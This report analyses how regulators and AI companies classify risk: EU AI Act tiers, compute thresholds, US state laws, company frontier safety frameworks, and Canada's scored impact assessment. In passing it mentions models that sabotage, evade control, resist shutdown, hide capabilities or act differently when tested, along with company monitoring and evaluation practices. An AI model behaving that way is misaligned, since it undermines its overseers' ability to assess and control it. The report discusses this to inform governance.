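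The draft is not quite consistent about agents. One passage applies this rule to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose. A later passage, read literally, denies the exemption to any system that is part of an agentic system, with no mention of purpose. The narrower version seems more plausible, because the Commission also accepts that parts can remain exempt if they are genuinely separable and their output does not influence the decision.

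The Act has no separate risk category for agents. The amending regulation mentions agentic AI in a new annex of codes, which describe the technologies that outside bodies are competent to assess. Agentic AI is listed there among the "emerging" technologies. An agent's code therefore affects who can assess it, but its risk category still depends on its purpose.

General-purpose systems, such as chat assistants that people can use for almost any office task, are harder to classify. In principle, a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use cannot be high-risk under Annex III. But the European Commission proposes to determine the intended purpose from everything the provider publishes, from advertisements to terms of service. If these materials present the system as suitable for all kinds of work and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses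 and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are technically feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service that forbids hiring decisions does not exclude that use if the advertisements show a manager using the assistant to choose between candidates.

The proposal stops providers from benefiting from vagueness. It could also put almost every general assistant in the high-risk tier by default, because most can rank CVs. Providers would presumably respond by adding the same exclusions to all their documents, and the classification would then depend heavily on how carefully they worded them. The proposal also faces a legal difficulty, because the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, and a court might find that the Commission comes close to merging the two.

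Exclusions also shift responsibility to others. If an employer repurposes an assistant that is not high-risk to rank job applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. The original provider normally has to supply documentation and technical access, but under the amended Article 25 it does not have to if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A small employer could therefore have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which such assistants run.

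### Transparency duties

Article 50 contains the duties behind the pyramid's "limited risk" level:

- Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
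- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

These duties have exceptions. For example, a deployer does not have to disclose that a text is AI-generated if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Human review changes the legal result here, unlike in the list of high-risk uses.

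The transparency duties in Article 50 can apply on top of the high-risk requirements. The hiring software is high-risk because it ranks applicants, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are chatting with a machine. If the provider removed the ranking and kept only a chat function that gives out interview times, the software would probably leave the high-risk tier, but the duty to inform would remain. The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*), less than two weeks before the duties took effect.

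### What applies now

The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation's most important effect is to postpone the high-risk rules.

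| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on generating intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
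| High-risk rules for regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to listed uses on 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to show they comply. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard out of those planned for high-risk systems.

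The postponement covers both the classification rules in Article 6 and the duties attached to them. In December 2026, the provider of the hiring software therefore has to tell applicants that they are chatting with AI, but it has no high-risk duties yet. Those duties will include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Some deployers will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

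Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even then. If a system is on the market before the rules apply to its category, its provider has to comply only after a significant change to the design. This exemption covers later units too, as long as one unit of the same type and model was on the market in time. A company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without having to comply. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Old and new systems that pose the same risk can therefore face different duties, although software companies may find it hard to leave a design unchanged for long.

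The guidelines are also late. The Commission was originally due to deliver them in February 2026 (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave 23 June as the last day for comments on the draft, but another firm, Arendt, gives 23 July as the closing date, so the Commission may have extended the consultation. There was no sign of a final version by early December. The only evidence for this is indirect: a list of official developments from mid-November doesn't mention one (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The draft's general advice on purpose and exemptions still fits the amended Act, but the draft predates the new definition of a safety component.

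### How far the categories follow risk

A provider classifies a system under Annex III without estimating the probability or severity of harm. Hiring software that wrongly rejects one good applicant in a thousand is in the same tier as software that wrongly rejects one in five. The provider has to analyse such errors only after classification, as part of the risk management required for high-risk systems. The Act is risk-based mainly in that legislators considered risk when they wrote the list.

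This strengthens Ebers's criticism that the EU chose its categories without enough evidence and without weighing risks against benefits. If the legislators misjudged a use, the later steps do little to correct the mistake. The exemption depends on the role a system plays in a decision, so a provider cannot obtain it by proving that the system is accurate or beneficial. For example, software that prioritizes emergency calls is on the list, and the lives it might save by getting ambulances to patients sooner do not affect its tier.

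High-risk systems are legal, which partly answers the point about benefits. Society does not lose those benefits outright, although compliance makes the systems more expensive and may delay them. Providers can check their own compliance for most listed uses, since only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor. The objection about evidence is harder to answer, because providers must pay to comply even when a high-risk label rests on a guess. The Act also imposes no high-risk duties on harmful uses that the legislators overlooked.

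Another critic, Gil Gasiola, objects to the pyramid because its layers suggest that every system belongs on exactly one level, whereas the Act's rules overlap. He proposes a binary decision diagram instead, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. The hiring software, for example, belongs on both the "high" and "limited" levels. Emotion recognition can be illegal in an office, while in a shop it is high-risk and also subject to a duty to inform customers. A diagram shows such combinations better, but it doesn't make the questions easier to answer. The chart requires a yes or no on whether a system materially influences a decision, which is a matter of degree.

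The main arguments for a closed list are certainty and uniformity. A provider can check Annex III before building a product, and the answer should be the same in Finland as in Portugal. If the Act covered any use with a "significant risk", every company would have to estimate the risk itself, and 27 countries might judge those estimates differently. The list also leaves most systems in the eight areas free of the high-risk requirements. But its certainty is limited, since the Commission's draft takes 451 numbered paragraphs to explain the classification.

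The Commission must review the list every year and can add, modify or remove uses without a full new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 7 sets out what the Commission must consider when it adds a use, including harm that has already occurred, how easily people can reverse the outcome, and the size and likelihood of the benefits. It must also consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it. Autonomy can therefore influence which uses are listed, although it has no effect on whether a particular product falls under a listed use. Ebers's complaint about benefits applies more to the original list than to this procedure.

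The Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas, and any new use must be at least as risky as those already listed. Companion chatbots for lonely people do not obviously belong to any of these areas. According to Uuk, the Act's advisory forum discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for its work in November 2026. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make companions a separate high-risk area. They would also have to amend it to ban another practice, as they did for intimate images, because the Commission cannot add to Article 5 on its own.

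## Risk levels for general-purpose models

Intended purpose does little to distinguish general-purpose models from one another, because the same model may be used in hiring software and in thousands of other products that correct essays, write database code or answer chemistry questions. Purpose is also a poor guide to the worst cases, because no provider intends its model to help someone grow a pathogen, and whether the model could do so depends on its abilities.

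Regulators and companies classify general-purpose models by three variables instead of purpose. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. *Tested capability* is what the model can do in evaluations. *Reach* is how many people and businesses use it. European Parliament Research summarises the AI Act as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

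### The EU's test for systemic risk

The Act has one upper tier for these models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, where each operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The Act therefore treats compute as evidence of capability, which remains the actual criterion.

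Developers can estimate the compute for a typical language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, a parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

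6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would use about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The formula covers only the main phase of training. Developers now also use a lot of compute in later phases, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error, and they have to add that compute separately.

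A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. For instance, if an expensive training run went badly, the provider could submit test results showing that the model is far behind the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the tier. Its provider must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

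The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the types of input and output. The fifth covers test results and includes the model's ability to learn new tasks, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The sixth is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The seventh is the number of registered end users.

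In its answers to common questions about agents, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. This criterion concerns what the model can do alone, whereas scales of autonomy usually describe the role its users keep. A model that can carry out a week-long software project unaided would score high even if every customer approved each of its steps.

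### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but below both American ones.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
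| Developer's annual revenue, for the full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's legislature originally passed a different test, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train such models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the thresholds into line with California's. The spending test would have covered a new company with billions from investors but hardly any sales. The revenue test leaves such a company outside the full duties, however capable its model is, because revenue mostly indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork.

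Neither state sets a level of dangerous capability. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework with their own thresholds and to explain how they check whether a model has crossed them. The law does define the catastrophes that the framework must address as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In each case, a model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's rules.

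### The companies' own levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current in early December, has four thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind.
- It can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
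- People rely heavily on it and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is autonomous and deceptive enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

For the first threshold, Anthropic promises at least its current protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. It promises similar protections for the second. Its plans for the fourth include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. No fixed test determines whether a model has reached any of these levels. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but in 2024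 it switched to requiring an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, because preset tests may miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can run a whole attack against a reasonably well-protected target is High. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention is Critical.

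OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it has set warning scores in advance. An internal group of leaders then reviews the results, can order deeper studies by experts, and judges the evidence as a whole. A model classified as High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one classified as Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI made its first Critical classification in September 2026, concluding in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the cybersecurity threshold.

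The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and development. It also includes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger security against theft of the model and, before wide release, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

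All three companies treat a model's ability to do AI research as a separate danger, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could bring on the other dangers before anyone is prepared for them.

| Company | What counts as reaching the level in AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
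| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
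| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Anthropic uses an example to show what it means for the pace of AI progress to double. If developers use three times as much compute in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. The pace has doubled if a single year brings two years of such gains, or 9 × 9 = 81.

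These thresholds measure autonomy as a capability, mostly regardless of how much a human supervises the model. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by assisting a human researcher well enough, even if the researcher directs every experiment. Until 2025, OpenAI tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single category. It then split off self-improvement and moved the abilities to act for long periods without direction, replicate, and resist shutdown to a list of subjects for further research. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is a partial exception because it depends on access and reliance as well as ability. A company could keep a model below that threshold by giving it less access.

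### Compute as a proxy

Training becomes more efficient over time, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration. After two years, a developer could match the capabilities of Llama 3.1 405B with a ninth of the compute, or about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Unlike Llama 3.1 405B, the new model would fall below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

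Besides missing small models that have become dangerous, the threshold can include large ones that no longer stand out. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those improve, a model trained with just over 10^25 operations falls further behind them. It still stays in the tier unless its provider successfully rebuts the presumption.

The main reply is that compute is only a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when no capability test is possible, and it is much harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a model could help a terrorist. The Commission can designate efficient models individually, and the Act requires it to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. As of July 2026, the official text still has the original threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend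 each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update that state's definitions. These are reasonable answers if the authorities use their powers quickly, but an efficient model stays out of the tier until the Commission identifies and designates it.

### Tests that understate capability

Capability tests avoid the problem of efficiency but can miss abilities. A model may do much better with the right tools or prompts, so a low score might only reflect poor testing. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both hidden capabilities and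 undetected awareness of testing among the limitations of its assessment.

OpenAI treats any one-off result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, and gives them the best available tools. A company can also act before the evidence is conclusive. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then required its strictest security for work involving the model, extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Acting early seems the better way to handle a doubtful result, though it takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing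 power as the activity being monitored.

Some thresholds cannot be tested in the ordinary sense. Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, for example, depends on a whole company's research and on what would have happened without AI. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. In November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had concluded in a report dated a day earlier that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Both conclusions can be true, but then the risk level no longer applies to any particular model.

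METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and also found the question difficult. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The public therefore has to take much of the classification on trust.

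### Companies that revise their own levels

A company that writes its own thresholds can move them when a model gets close. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. In the first, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In the current version, it separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise about the second. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of AI development.

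The July 2026 revision narrowed the AI research threshold. It explicitly excludes cases where AI tools double the speed of research compared with a world without them, but other sources of progress slow down and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is some evidence against that. The change is defensible, but it means that AI could take over a large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

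OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because they played no practical role. It also removed persuasion because the harms did not fit its definition of severe. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised the revision for downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Harmful manipulation has since returned as one of four areas with risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices fit the new legal requirements. The same four areas appear in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor.

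Developers can have good reason to revise their risk thresholds. Early thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and a company that could never correct them would end up guarding against the wrong things. Anthropic, for example, once treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then concluded that the level it had chosen did not justify them. Publishing a record of changes lets outsiders judge each one. California law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the developer can still choose a weaker threshold as long as it explains the choice.

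Anthropic's chief executive called for firmer limits in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without humans. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that, on the day the essay appeared, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's written plan for the AI research threshold contains no such pause, so the company went further than its own classification required and can end the pause at its own discretion.

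## Impact levels in government rules and national laws

Some governments classify AI systems by how their decisions affect people, because that effect is easier to estimate when a system has a specific use. A government office that automates decisions on disability benefits, for example, knows who will receive the decisions and roughly how a wrong one would harm them. A threshold for a general-purpose model is harder to set because it has to allow for anything people might do with the model. Canada classifies systems by their effect using a scored questionnaire, while the United States, South Korea and Colorado rely on legal definitions.

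### What Canada assesses

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing claims for benefits, admitting people to the country and authorising a drug for sale. The directive also covers systems that only supply a score or summary to an officer who then decides. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by keeping a human in charge, just as a provider can't use human oversight to take a system off the EU's list of high-risk uses.

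Canada's directive also covers software that is not AI. The simple filter that screens out job applicants without a degree falls outside the EU AI Act, but it would probably need an assessment in Canada if a department chose the rule by its own judgement. It would not need one if a regulation clearly required the degree, because the directive excludes systems that only apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

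The department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, when it must also publish the results. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact), and the level determines many of the department's duties.

### From answers to a level

In the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, there are 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. An earlier version of the tool had 51 and 34. The risk questions fall into six areas:

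| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The wording of the questions appears in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). In the impact area, the department rates how strongly a decision could affect five things:

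- people's rights and freedoms
- their equality, dignity, privacy and personal autonomy
- their health and well-being
- their economic interests
- the sustainability of an ecosystem

Each rating has four steps, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The department also chooses from four answers on how reversible the effects are, and from another four on how long they could last, from brief to perpetual. Topics in the other areas include public scrutiny of the project, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it keeps learning while in use, and who collected the data.

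The points add up to the *raw impact score*. The mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77 points: 10 for consulting other people and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, may deduct 15% from its raw score.

The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
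|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

As an example with invented answers, suppose a department builds software that scores applications for a disability benefit. It gets 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 34 for impact and 28 for data:

12 + 9 + 8 + 4 + 34 + 28 = 95

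95 ÷ 169 ≈ 56%, which is level III

If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the deduction applies:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75

80.75 ÷ 169 ≈ 48%, which is level II

One mitigation point can thus move the software down a level, although a wrong refusal would hurt an applicant just as much as before.

### What each level requires

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes each impact level by how large a decision's effects are and whether they can be undone. Level I effects are usually reversible and brief, level II effects are likely reversible and short-term, level III effects can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing, and level IV effects are often irreversible and perpetual. A fishing licence that arrives a week late would probably fit level I, while sending a refugee back to a country where they are in danger would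 fit level IV.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes adding the context and the sensitivity of the data to these descriptions. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table follows the proposal, and the adopted text may differ in details.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
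|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As level II | As level II |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different population groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
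| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every impact level. A department must tell people that software will make or assist the decision, consult its lawyers early, test the system for bias and tell people how to challenge the result.

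The step from level II to level III matters most for autonomy. At level II and below, a system can refuse a benefit without an official reviewing the case, although staff must check the system's quality and be able to override it. From level III up, a human must be involved during the process and make the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions. If so, an agent at level III could prepare a decision but not make it. An official could still sign a decision without really making it, which is a separate problem.

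Canada's scheme treats autonomy mainly as something to limit once a system's impact is known. But autonomy also affects the impact score, because the department must state whether it plans full or partial automation, and this could make the rule circular. Suppose a fully automated system scores 87 points, just over 51%, and the department must add a human decision-maker. If partial automation carries three fewer points, a new assessment would give 84 points, just under 50%, and the system would drop to level II, where no human decision is required. The Secretariat's instructions partly prevent this, because carrying out the measures a level requires does not change the level, although a new assessment with updated information can.

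### Where the score departs from the impact

The impact area supplies 52 of the 169 available points, so a system with the worst possible answers to every question there and no points elsewhere would score 31% and be placed at level II. No real system would score this way, but less extreme cases can have the same problem. A system with full marks in every area except data, and none for data, would score 114 points, or 67%, which is too low for level IV even if the harm were permanent.

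Counting the other areas can reasonably be defended, because opaque algorithms and poor data make mistakes more likely or harder to find. Those points therefore stand in for probability, which the assessment otherwise hardly measures. None of the risk questions requires the department to state an error rate, so the rate doesn't directly affect the level. The same is true under the EU's list.

The Canadian method also adds points instead of multiplying probability by severity. A rare but permanent harm therefore keeps all the points for its permanence, whereas multiplying by a low probability could reduce its score to almost nothing. This is an advantage for decisions about people's rights, because a wrongful deportation does no less harm to the person deported when such errors are rare. But adding points also lets good answers about the project or the data offset bad ones about the effects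 on people. A rule that assigned level IV to any system with a severe and irreversible effect would avoid this, though the highest level would then depend on two or three judgements that a department could easily understate.

Mitigation credits create a different distortion because the deduction is a percentage of the raw score, so systems that start higher get a larger deduction. Systems with raw scores between 76% and about 88%, roughly half of the level IV band, can drop to level III. About a third of the level III band can drop a level, and less than a fifth of the level II band can. The credit is thus most likely to relax the rules where a mistake could do the most damage, although a system close to the maximum score stays at level IV even with the credit.

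Some of the measures behind the credit reduce harm. A quick appeal can restore a benefit before the applicant falls behind on rent, and representative data can prevent a wrong refusal. An audit trail mostly helps people find out afterwards what went wrong. Because the credit depends on the total, a department could earn it with good records and wide consultation while its appeal process remained fairly weak. A better design might let each measure reduce only the part of the score it affects, though this would make the form much more complicated.

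If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. A few questions have an "unsure" or "unknown" option, including those on whether the training data are representative or biased. On the other questions, a department that has investigated a possible harm may score higher than one that has not. This rule avoids inflating scores early in a project, when much is undecided, but it would be safer to score unknowns high and let the department lower its score by finding the answers.

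### Departments that score themselves

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questions about it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the older form for seemingly subjective yes-or-no questions with no room for explanation, such as whether the stakes of a decision were very high. The 2025 revision no longer contains the question about stakes. It has more four-step ratings and asks for written reasons alongside most of them, which critics can at least dispute. The department still has to answer yes or no on whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret or explain.

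The difference between "moderate" and "high" is also unsettled. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian legislators that departments had looked for the standard they were supposed to meet, but nobody had developed one (testimony published by openparliament.ca). Two careful departments could therefore rate the loss of three months' benefits differently, and a department that wants to avoid level III could choose the lower rating.

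Outside review provides a check, especially since the text proposed in 2024 extends it to the assessment itself. However, guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) confirms that only projects at levels II to IV must undergo peer review. A system that a department wrongly places at level I therefore never reaches the experts who might notice the mistake. Journalists and advocacy groups can read the published assessment, but they usually know less about the system than a reviewer would.

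Published assessments show little about how impact levels would be distributed across the whole government, because a disproportionate share come from one department. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) listed seven assessments by the department as of December 2023. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found in 2024 that immigration systems accounted for nearly half of all published assessments, so the total then was probably below thirty.

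The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload report a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 under an older version of the assessment. The tool got no deduction for mitigation, but its raw score was already low enough for level I. At that level, the department did not have to arrange peer review, analyse the effects on different population groups or notify the people concerned. The wording proposed in 2024 would require notice even at level I.

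The immigration department says in its *Question Period Note* (2026) that only trained officers refuse applications. Its software tools can identify routine applications for faster processing. This arrangement limits the most serious direct harm, a refusal by software, and probably makes a lower impact level easier to justify. However, applicants whose cases the software does not identify as routine may still wait longer than others.

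### Systems without an assessment

The directive's scope leaves out some systems with large effects. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or to the Canadian Armed Forces. It also exempts national security systems, although the government encourages departments to comply as far as they can without harming security. Systems from before April 2020 need no assessment until someone modifies them significantly. Retraining a model does not count as a significant modification if it has little effect on what the system does, so an old system can be retrained and used for years without an assessment.

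A public list of AI systems could help outsiders find missing assessments. Canada released its first federal AI Register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register's 409 systems from 42 institutions and found that institutions use 86% of them internally for efficiency. It argues that the register presents AI as reliable tooling and hides the human discretion needed to run it. A system with only internal users can still need an assessment. For example, the directive covers software that summarises a file for an officer deciding on a benefit.

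Most of the 409 systems may well be outside the directive for good reasons, for example because they translate documents or search archives. The fields Das and colleagues describe include each system's capabilities, data sources and developer, but not its impact level. To tell whether a system should have an assessment, a reader must therefore work out from a short description whether the system contributes to a decision about someone.

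### The American classes

The US federal government classifies AI by its potential effects, without using points or percentage bands. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-24-10, which defined two classes of AI that needed extra safeguards. *Safety-impacting* AI could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. *Rights-impacting* AI served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to essential government services. A system could belong to both classes.

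OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which has a single class of *high-impact* AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and give those affected a way to appeal. With a single class, agencies no longer have to decide whether a system such as a medical triage tool affects rights, safety or both. But the new memorandum dropped some duties that had applied only to rights-impacting systems, including a specific assessment of equity and fairness.

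Under the "principal basis" test, classification depends on how much a decision relies on the software. Suppose an agency's software flags benefit claims as suspicious, and an investigator then collects evidence and refuses some of them. The agency can argue that the investigator's evidence, not the flag, is the principal basis for each refusal. But the flag is clearly the principal basis for opening the investigation, which may delay payment by months. The classification therefore depends on which decision the agency examines and whether it considers the delay significant.

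An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard for a particular use. The officer must explain in writing why the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Unlike the Canadian deduction, a waiver does not lower the system's class, so the system remains visible as high-impact. The drawback is that the officer works for the agency that benefits from the waiver, though the agency must report each waiver to OMB.

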